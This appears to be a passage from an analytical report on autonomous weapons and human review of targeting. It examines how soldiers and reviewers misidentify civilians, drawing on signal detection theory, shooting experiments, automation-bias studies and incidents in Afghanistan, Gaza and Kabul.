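| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

Several officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner. They found the crisp packet in his pocket.

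The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police arrived 17 minutes later. One of the three reviewers worked with the county police department. Under the school system's procedure, however, other staff also receive each alert and cancellation "for awareness purposes", so the principal could report the alert through a channel the reviewers did not control. She did so 11 minutes after the cancellation, and the school system's timeline does not explain why. The school system responded by planning more training and telling administrators to contact the head of school safety if they have concerns.

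More time for the reviewers would have made no difference here, because the cancellation stopped the response inside Omnilert but did not prevent a person from passing on the original alert. The same can happen in a city at war if the software sends a suspected fighter's position to both a drone team and a mortar crew. Even if a supervisor turns the drone away in time, the mortar crew could still fire on the old coordinates if it never receives the correction.

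## How often people misidentify targets without a machine's advice

The mistakes people make on their own are the baseline for judging autonomous weapons and human reviewers. Experiments measure how often people make them, but in artificial settings. Investigations of real attacks show how particular mistakes happened but, as with the air defence cases, can't give a rate.

### Sensitivity and criterion

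A soldier may shoot a civilian because he cannot tell civilians from fighters, or because he is willing to shoot on little evidence. Psychologists who study decisions under uncertainty use signal detection theory to measure the two separately. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell fighters from civilians. The *criterion* is how much evidence he needs before he treats someone as a fighter, much like the threshold in detection software.

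Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, calculate both from the detection rate H and the false alarm rate F:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A criterion below zero means a bias towards shooting. A calm soldier who recognises 90% of fighters and mistakes 10% of civilians for fighters has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0.

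When he hurries, he takes in less information, so his sensitivity falls. If every moment of looking adds independent information, sensitivity grows with the square root of the time, so halving the time reduces it from 2.56 to 2.56/√2, or 1.81. Fear may also move his criterion. In this invented example, it moves to −0.5.

| The soldier is | Sensitivity | Criterion | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
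|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Hurried | 1.81 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| Frightened | 2.56 | −0.5 | 96% | 22% |
| Hurried and frightened | 1.81 | −0.5 | 92% | 34% |

The soldier in the last row mistakes more than three times as many civilians for fighters as the calm soldier does. Because he also recognises slightly more fighters, a commander who counted only missed fighters would notice nothing wrong.

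His bias may even be rational from where he stands. The cost rule from the section on error rates implies that the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)C / (pM)] / d′

where C and M are again the costs of killing a civilian and of missing a fighter, and p is the share of fighters he expects. For the frightened soldier in the table, a criterion of −0.5 makes sense if M, or the odds that the person is a fighter, has become 3.6 times as high. A soldier who thinks he will die if he hesitates and a drone crew who are convinced they have found a bomber will therefore both accept weaker evidence, although the crew are in no danger.

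In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, 60 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They were biased towards answering "same person" when limited to four or two seconds, but not at six or eight. They were less able to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones at four seconds than at six, but not clearly less able at two.

### Experiments with soldiers and police

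US soldiers in a simulator fired at more than a fifth of the unarmed people they saw. In *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) showed 356 soldiers at two bases life-size pictures for one second each. In 25 pictures someone was pointing a weapon at the soldier, and in five the person was unarmed. A soldier who noticed that mix had good reason to fire on weaker evidence, because the odds that the next person was armed were five to one, whereas in a market they might be one to twenty.

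In one experiment, fear made police officers shoot more suspects who were surrendering. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, showed 36 officers videos of suspects who either drew a gun and fired or surrendered with empty hands. In half of the trials, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. This threat raised the share of surrendering suspects they shot from about 12% to about 18%, according to *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the experiment. Fear hardly changed where the officers looked. Their mistaken shots came about a tenth of a second sooner than their correct ones, which suggests that they often fired before they had taken in whether the suspect was holding a gun.

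Cantelon and her co-authors did not find this effect of fear. They had 79 soldiers decide whether to shoot virtual figures in friendly or enemy camouflage. In one of two sessions, an electric belt gave the soldiers a shock for each mistake. The threat of a shock did not significantly change sensitivity or criterion. The researchers point out that the soldiers reported little anxiety. It may also matter that soldiers received shocks both for shooting a friend and for failing to shoot an enemy, so fear of a shock gave them no reason to favour shooting.

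Uncertainty had a much larger effect. The soldiers shot 27 to 29% of the friendly figures when the two camouflage patterns were blended, compared with 11 to 12% when the patterns were clear. The average rates in the session without shocks imply that sensitivity fell only from about 1.6 to 1.4, while the criterion moved from about 0.4 to −0.2, meaning that the soldiers became readier to shoot when they were less sure. Article 50 requires the opposite when there is doubt whether someone is a civilian.

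In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021), 24 US soldiers and Marines cleared a building with training ammunition. Each met live actors playing an armed attacker, an unarmed man behaving aggressively and an unarmed man standing passively. Seven of the 24 shot at least one unarmed man. Six shot the aggressive man and two shot the passive one, a total of eight mistakes in 48 encounters with unarmed men.

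| Experiment | Participants | Time to decide | Unarmed or friendly people shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanesco and colleagues | 331 soldiers with usable results | 1 second | 29% at one base, 22% at the other |
| Nieuwenhuys and colleagues | 36 police officers | No limit reported; correct shots took about half a second | 12%, or 18% with the cannon on |
| Cantelon and colleagues | 79 soldiers | While the figure walked closer | 11–12% if clear, 27–29% if blended |
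| Biggs and colleagues | 24 soldiers and Marines | No limit reported | 17% before training |

These figures are not rates for real patrols. If the 22% figure were, a patrol crossing a market with 95 civilians would shoot about 21 of them. Outside a laboratory, soldiers can take cover, shout a warning or wait, and most of the people they pass give them no reason to consider shooting. Participants in experiments may also be more careless when nobody can die. Police cadets in *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training* behaved more cautiously with live ammunition than trainees usually do with non-lethal equipment.

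In other ways the experiments were easier than combat. Three of the four tested only whether participants could tell if someone was armed, so shooting the armed shopkeeper would have counted as correct. The participants also stood close to life-size people whose hands they could see. According to *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increasingly fixed their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand. A rifleman across a smoky street, or a drone crew looking at rooftops, may not be able to see that object. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* found that mental fatigue also worsened soldiers' shooting decisions at an American army range.

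### Whether training reduces the errors

In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (2015), Biggs, Cain and Mitroff tested whether people shoot civilians because they cannot stop an action they have already begun. The participants were 88 young adults playing a shooting game on a Nintendo Wii, according to Labroots' *Training Can Keep Cops From Trigger Errors*. Those who did worse in separate tests of holding back a response shot more civilians. Some participants then practised holding back in three one-hour sessions and tended to shoot fewer civilians afterwards, while a group that practised visual search did not improve.

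The comparison group makes it unlikely that the gain came from playing the game twice. But the players were not soldiers, and the researchers still wanted to find out how long the effect would last (Duke Today, 2015). *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* (Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) later found improvements among police officers firing live ammunition from their own weapons.

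In the 2021 experiment with actors, none of the 24 participants shot an unarmed man after a close-combat course. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the participants had already been through one such test. With a sample this small, the true share who would shoot an unarmed man could still be as high as about 12%. The human baseline therefore depends on who is shooting and how they have trained, and a manufacturer could make its weapon look better by comparing it with untrained conscripts.

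### Misidentification in Afghanistan

Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations. This contradicts the common belief that civilians mostly die because they are near a real target. CNA does not say how many civilians the troops encountered and left alone, so the figure does not give a false alarm rate.

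CNA reports that the grass-cutting incident mentioned earlier took place in Kunar province in May 2011. The victims were girls aged 6 to 17. The soldiers took them for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass, and one sickle looked like a slung weapon. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and the soldiers expected another attack that day. In signal detection terms, distance made it harder for them to tell civilians from fighters (lower sensitivity), and after the week of attacks they needed less evidence to judge someone a fighter (a lower criterion).

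After a firefight in February 2010, American snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch holding an object. They could not tell through their scopes that he was a local farmer. Afghan police officers beside them knew him, but recognised him only after he was dead.

Nine days later, in Uruzgan province, the crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours, believing they carried fighters on their way to attack an American team. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and drove away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team. Analysts watching the video at another site told the crew that there were children, but the ground force that made the decision never heard this. Helicopters then attacked, killing or wounding 23 civilians.

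The helicopter pilots stopped the attack when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, running from the vehicles. So people noticed the mistake both before the attack, when the analysts' warning got lost, and during it, when the pilots stopped too late to save many of the victims.

### The hostages in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. Yotam Haim, Alon Shamriz and Samer Talalka were shirtless, and one carried a stick with a white cloth. A soldier took them for a threat and opened fire, killing two. The third fled into a building but was later killed too.

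According to the Israeli military's inquiry, commanders then ordered the troops to hold fire so that they could identify him. About fifteen minutes later, the battalion commander heard a cry for help in Hebrew and called to the man to come out. When he emerged, he was shot by two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a nearby tank.

The soldiers correctly saw three men but misjudged their status. Even if the men had been Hamas fighters, the troops could not lawfully have shot them while they were clearly trying to surrender. Haste may explain the first shots, but there had been clues for days. Soldiers had heard calls for help in Hebrew on 10 December and suspected a Hamas trick, and a drone had filmed signs asking for help on a nearby building. The third man's death was partly a failure of communication, because a commander had recognised the danger and given the right order.

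### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that watching a target for longer does not always prevent misidentification. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. American intelligence expected another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and drone crews followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching him apparently mistook the water containers he loaded into the car for explosives. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

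Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. He also said the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though viewers could easily have missed the child in real time.

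Watching someone for a long time can strengthen a false belief about him. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew think there is a 10% chance that a driver is a bomber, and then see him do eight ordinary things, such as collecting a colleague or loading containers. If a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to do each of these things, the chance should stay at 10%. But if the crew treat each one as 1.5 times as likely to come from a bomber, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26, which takes their estimate to 74%, and a few more hours of similar behaviour would make them almost certain.

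Time pressure still mattered at the end, because the commanders believed an attack was imminent and had only minutes to notice the child. But they fired because they believed Ahmadi was a bomber, and they had spent most of the day forming that belief. Watching him for longer could have saved the family only if somebody had used the time to look for evidence that he was not a bomber, such as by finding out who owned the building where he had stopped.

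### A Ranger's account

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

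This was friendly fire on a mountain, not the shooting of civilians in a city, but it shows how leaders often make judgements in combat. Ramos relied on people he trusted, as an officer on the Vincennes did, without seeing the target himself or weighing the evidence at length. Their reports agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if everyone has heard the same intercepts and expects the enemy in the same place.

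Faulty memory is another reason to be careful with such accounts. In a training duel in the experiment by Biggs and colleagues, each participant took an average of 69 hits from training rounds. Immediately afterwards, participants underestimated their hits by about 43.

Ramos thinks software might have helped him by flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting it decide. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, giving the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He is right that a person can draw on much more context than an image provides. But, as he admits, his own case doesn't show that people use that context well under fire.

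### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier, when real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He thinks it is only a matter of time before better sensors and software make autonomous weapons comply with the law "better than human soldiers ever have or ever will".

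Heller considers a scenario that critics often use, in which children run at a soldier with toy guns and their mother screams. To hold his fire, the soldier must recognise her fear, see that the children are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon in time. If he had a 90% chance of getting each step right, he would get all four right only 66% of the time. Heller accepts that a human may be needed in such a case, but doubts that an exhausted recruit who has just lost a friend would succeed. CNA makes a similar point about mental illness. At a UN meeting in 2017, an observer worried that a machine would not notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill, but American soldiers in Afghanistan had killed several people without noticing that they were mentally ill.

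The Shejaiya shooting supports Heller's argument. A machine that reliably recognised a white cloth and had a fixed rule not to attack anyone carrying one would have spared the hostages, even if the army using it expected tricks from Hamas. The Kabul strike supports his argument less well, because the drone crews were in no danger. A machine has no fear, but its users can still give it false information, such as a description of the wrong white car.

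Errors can also repeat across every copy of the software. Suppose 100 soldiers each meet a plumber carrying a pipe wrench, and each has a 10% chance of killing him. About ten plumbers would die, and news of the first death may make the other soldiers more careful. A drone might wrongly flag only 5% of civilians overall but mistake a wrench for a rifle every time. If 100 such drones each met a plumber, they would kill all 100 unless somebody noticed in time. However, one software update could correct every drone much faster than an army could retrain all its soldiers.

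People share errors too, as Heller's examples show. In experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Race did not affect how well participants could tell guns from other objects, only how sure they needed to be before shooting. In another experiment, American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress, a bias that soldiers throughout an army could share when fighting in a city.

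No public test has given soldiers and an autonomous weapon the same task, so this evidence of human error cannot show that machines do better. In the experiments, people mostly had to judge whether someone was armed, while in the detector tests described earlier, the software only had to find people or vehicles. A fair test would show both the same street scenes, with a realistic share of civilians, and the testers would know who was a civilian. It would count missed fighters as well as civilians wrongly attacked. It would include people like the shopkeeper, and let the soldiers wait or ask a question if they could do so in the field.

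CNA recommended in 2018 that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. It added that if the autonomous weapon made this mistake less often, using it might count as one of the feasible precautions that Article 57 requires.

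## What people do when the machine's identification is wrong

A reviewer sees the machine's answer as well as the picture, so experiments on people working without a machine's answer cannot show how well he will do. Automation bias may lead him to accept a "fighter" label on a plumber when he would have doubted it on his own. He may also show algorithm aversion, rejecting the machine's advice when it is correct. This can lead to civilian deaths too, if the software marks a man as a civilian and the reviewer overrules it.

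### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people a simulated drone mission and a robot adviser whose advice was random. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, with no pause between them. Four pictures had an enemy symbol and four had a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

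The robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they got no feedback during the mission on who had been right. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so a participant could not protect civilians by never firing.

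The first experiment had 135 students. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about the missile 61.9% of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy over all rounds was about 63%. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

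The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, had a similar result. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the machine disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. They changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. A label on a screen may therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking robot.

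In both experiments, participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds when the machine disagreed than those who had first identified enemies. This is mildly reassuring for civilians whom the machine mislabels as enemies, provided reviewers form their own opinion before they see the label.

The participants had some reason to defer to the robot, although Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly overtrust unreliable AI. On average, participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If a participant is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, he should expect the robot to be right in 61% of their disagreements, so switching makes sense.

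The researchers suggest that people could have inferred the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed, but that would have been difficult in 12 rounds. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with this participant in about 37% of rounds, and would have had about a one in four chance of disagreeing in six or more of the 12. The participants' main error was overestimating the robot, and they had almost no information to correct that estimate.

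They could also look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so looking longer could not help. The researchers say they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets, and they call for tests with soldiers and police. An operator can normally still see the video, so the experiment is closest to cases where the video shows too little to make an identification, such as the wrench that appears as a line one pixel thick.

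### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

Participants in another experiment could check the machine's advice against a picture. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants could tell from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

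Participants changed 23% of their answers. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. The advice was often correct, so switching was not always a mistake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. By the study's measure, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

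The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality than the public did. They switched almost twice as often when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), whereas the description made hardly any difference to the public. The cadets were more worried about the dangers of AI and less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The difference could have other causes. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets contacted completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. Still, the cadets'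 advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and trust in it.

### What the percentages are shares of

The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of the 516 easier rounds with AI advice (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate how often automation bias occurred because the totals include rounds in which the advice was correct, when nobody could have made this mistake.

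Since the advice was right or wrong at random, only about half of these rounds, roughly 258 and 796, should have contained wrong advice. Dividing by those numbers gives 7.8% and 18.0%. Kahn and colleagues' statistical analysis of the wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusted for differences between the groups, gives 8.3% and 18.2%. The rates therefore double almost entirely because the denominator is smaller, and the adjustment changes them little.

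Even these higher rates leave out some of the AI's mistakes that people failed to catch. They count only switches from a right answer to a wrong one. If a cadet mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI confirmed it, the study did not count his answer as automation bias, even though the friendly aircraft would still be lost in a real attack.

The 45% figure for algorithm aversion seems to include rounds without any aversion, in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer and the participant kept it. If half of the advice was correct, 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice, and it is hard to believe that people overruled the AI that often. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The figure is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that people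 reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

### How many of the machine's mistakes people catch

A commander needs to know how many of the machine's wrong labels a reviewer will reject. The published figures from Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment allow a rough calculation. In every 100 disagreements with the machine, participants started with about 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones. They reversed 58 answers and ended with 54 right. They must therefore have kept 34 of the right answers, dropped 38, and corrected 20 of the wrong ones, which means they rejected about 34 of the machine's 72 wrong labels.

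The robot was therefore wrong in 72 of these disagreements, and participants kept their own answers in 34 of those. In 100 rounds of agreement, it would have confirmed another 28 wrong answers, and participants would have kept nearly all of them. In total, they would have rejected about 34 of 100 pieces of wrong advice.

The same calculation gives about 20 for the second experiment. That figure is less certain, because it implies that people dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones, and the researchers found the opposite with their statistical model.

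A third study used advice with errors that anybody could have spotted. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue by deciding which of two colours was more common among the 2,500 cells in each picture. Half of the students also saw a label above each picture, supposedly from an AI. The label was right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for the ten in which the colours were split 60 to 40.

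Students with the label misjudged an average of 2.21 of those ten pictures, compared with 0.69 for students without it. The number of errors varied so widely that some students probably copied most of the wrong labels while many copied none. In a later experiment, participants kept making the AI's errors after the researchers removed the labels. If reviewers learn the software's errors in the same way, an army could not measure their accuracy without it by switching it off for a day.

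The table compares the three studies. For the aircraft task, the last column is the practice score minus the adjusted rate of switching to a wrong answer. Participants practised on clear pictures with no time limit, so the true figures are probably lower.

| Participants | Could they check the evidence? | Right without advice | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students | No, they relied on memory | 72% | About 34% |
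| Holbrook and colleagues, online adults | No, they relied on memory | 65% | About 20% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Yes, within 10 seconds | 77% | About 69% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Yes, within 10 seconds | 52% | About 34% |
| Vicente and Matute, students | Yes | 93% | 78% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in every group, by 8 to 18 percentage points when people could check the evidence and by about 38 to 45 points when they could not. The studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not prove that checking made the difference. That explanation is plausible, though, and the comparison suggests that a reviewer is much more useful when the drone's picture is clear enough to show that the machine has mistaken a wrench for a rifle.

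In the earlier street with five fighters and 95 civilians, the software wrongly flagged 4.75 civilians, and 49% of the people it flagged were fighters. A reviewer who caught 69% of the wrong flags would leave about 1.5 civilians approved for attack, and one who caught 34% would leave about 3.1. If the reviewer also approved every fighter the software flagged, fighters would make up 75% of the people approved in the first case and 59% in the second. Either reviewer would be better than none, but neither reaches the 90% catch rate in the more hopeful version of that example. The participants were looking at symbols, aircraft and coloured cells, and people in a street may be harder to judge.

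### Older experiments on soldiers' tasks

People don't always defer to machines. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. After each photograph, they saw a decision aid's verdict and could use either that or their own. They preferred their own judgement, even though the aid was more accurate.

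The term "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, also described by Love and colleagues, in which people lost more trust in an algorithm than in a human after seeing the same forecasting mistake. This may help explain why participants in the study by Holbrook and colleagues deferred to the robot so much, since they never learned when it was wrong. People using a drone that destroys itself and sends back no video have just as little chance to learn of its mistakes.

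Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct output from the ship's combat system. That is a loose use of the term, since the officer advising the captain had not looked at the system's figures.

The form of the answer also matters. Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of two colours in a display, showed them a machine's estimate and let them revise their own. Most moved part of the way towards the machine's estimate. In similar earlier studies, people moved about 30% of the way on average.

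When a reviewer can only approve or reject a target, even moderate trust in the software can reverse his decision. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that the man on the screen is a fighter, and the software puts it at 90%. If he moves his estimate 30% of the way toward the software's, it rises to 55%. That changes his answer from no to yes if the rules allow an attack above 50%, but not if they require 90%.

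In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a rifle-mounted identification aid in a simulated battle. This kind of aid sends out a signal, and friendly soldiers' equipment replies. A reply reliably identifies a friend, but without one the aid can report only "unknown", which may mean an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed. Participants relied on "unknown" responses more appropriately when they were told how reliable those responses were. In a city, every civilian would be "unknown", because civilians do not carry the equipment.

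In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had participants choose which enemy unit to attack and with which friendly unit. The automation's mistakes harmed their decisions more when it recommended a choice than when it only organised the information. This may be because people given only the information still have to compare the options themselves, and may notice that something does not fit. Target lists like those in Gaza and Iran contain recommendations, so they are closer to the riskier kind of automation.

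### Long watches and rare mistakes

A supervisor may also fail to notice an error because almost nothing happens for long periods. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to report the occasional step that was twice as long. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of these double steps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

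Someone supervising autonomous weapons could easily have a job like this. He may watch correct identifications for hours and then have to notice a wrong one and press a button within a few seconds. In the earlier five-second example, he had one second to notice that something was wrong, assuming he was paying full attention.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are not tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff check bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner. They also need more evidence before they say they have found something, a change known in signal detection theory as a shift in criterion.

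A person reviewing targets has to catch the software's mistakes, which are rare. Better software makes them rarer, which may make the reviewer worse at finding them. If Wolfe and colleagues' figures applied to 1,000 flagged people, the results would be as follows.

| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags among 1,000 | Share the reviewer misses | Civilians approved for attack |
|---|---|---|---|
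| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The fewest civilians still die with the best software. But if an army tested its reviewers with the worst software and assumed they would still miss only 7% of mistakes with better software, it would expect fewer than one death in the last row instead of three.

If half the people flagged in a market were civilians, mistakes would not be rare, so this effect should be small. It should matter more where mistakes are rarer, because the software is accurate or the place was chosen using good intelligence. The experiments on advice do not measure the effect because the adviser was wrong too often, about half the time in the studies by Holbrook and colleagues and by Kahn and colleagues, and in a sixth of the pictures in the study by Vicente and Matute.

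Research on automation is consistent with this. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice might therefore rise if they used a system that had been right for months.

### Whether time pressure makes it worse

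Most of the evidence so far shows that people follow wrong advice, but it doesn't show that haste is the cause. Holbrook and colleagues let their participants take as long as they wanted. Horowitz and Kahn used two time limits, and people switched their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had a limit of 7 seconds instead of 10, hid one of the aircraft's features completely instead of partly, and always came last, so the extra switching could be due to haste, poorer pictures or tiredness. It may also have been sensible to rely more on advice when a feature was missing.

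The time limit also seems to have applied to the first identification, before the advice appeared. If so, it reduced the time participants had to look at the aircraft themselves, but not the time they had to judge the advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, varied time pressure on its own, though in medicine. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model that was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each session, the experts had a time limit for half of the images.

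The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the harm that time pressure had done when they worked alone. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but under one the experts relied more on the AI, and when they went wrong, their estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

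With 28 experts and 20 images, 7% is only about 39 cases, or roughly 20 with a time limit and 20 without. A study this small could easily miss a moderate difference in frequency between the two conditions. The 7% is also a share of all assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice did harm, as does the 3.9% for the cadets.

Larger errors matter in medicine because the size of a wrong estimate can affect treatment. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a target is either right or wrong, so the relevant measure is how often errors occur, and the study found no increase in their frequency.

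Other experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Rice and colleagues, in which people relied more on automation when they had little time, and a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey, in which they relied on it less. Someone in a hurry may accept the machine's answer to save effort, or ignore it for lack of time to read and consider it. A large coloured box around a person takes almost no time to read, so a weapon's display that uses one may encourage people to accept the machine's answer.

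It is therefore too early to claim that time pressure makes reviewers approve the machine's identifications without scrutiny. There is better evidence that people see less when they have less time, as the experiments on unaided judgement found. A hurried reviewer is then less able to tell whether the machine is wrong, and may run out of time to stop the attack even if he doubts the software.

### The experiment that is missing

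No published experiment seems to have measured how many mistaken attacks trained supervisors stop when they oversee autonomous weapons in a realistic city street. The existing studies leave out several conditions that such supervisors would face.

One of them is the effect of doing nothing. In all the recent experiments on advice described above, participants had to give an answer, as a human in the loop does, whereas a supervisor on the loop can let an attack go ahead by staying silent. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Such an error would let an autonomous weapon kill the plumber, and a supervisor who is unsure, distracted or slow makes it without deciding anything.

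The results may also depend on when the reviewer sees the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues, Kahn and colleagues, and Love and colleagues all asked participants for their own answer before showing them the machine's, which gives people an opinion to defend. A weapon's screen normally shows the label with the picture, as in Vicente and Matute's study, so the reviewer may never form an independent view. The cadets' results could therefore be too optimistic.

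Each task also had a right answer that participants could in principle find in the picture or remember. None tested whether a reviewer would question a correct label that led to a wrong conclusion, as with the shopkeeper's rifle.

Most of the participants were students or members of the public, and the cadets were not yet officers. They worked for minutes rather than a night shift, and neither they nor their colleagues were under fire. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, similarly criticises most research on machines' moral advice for relying on short interactions and dilemmas with only two options. A supervisor in a real operation might also be able to delay the attack, send the drone round for a second look or check with a nearby patrol.

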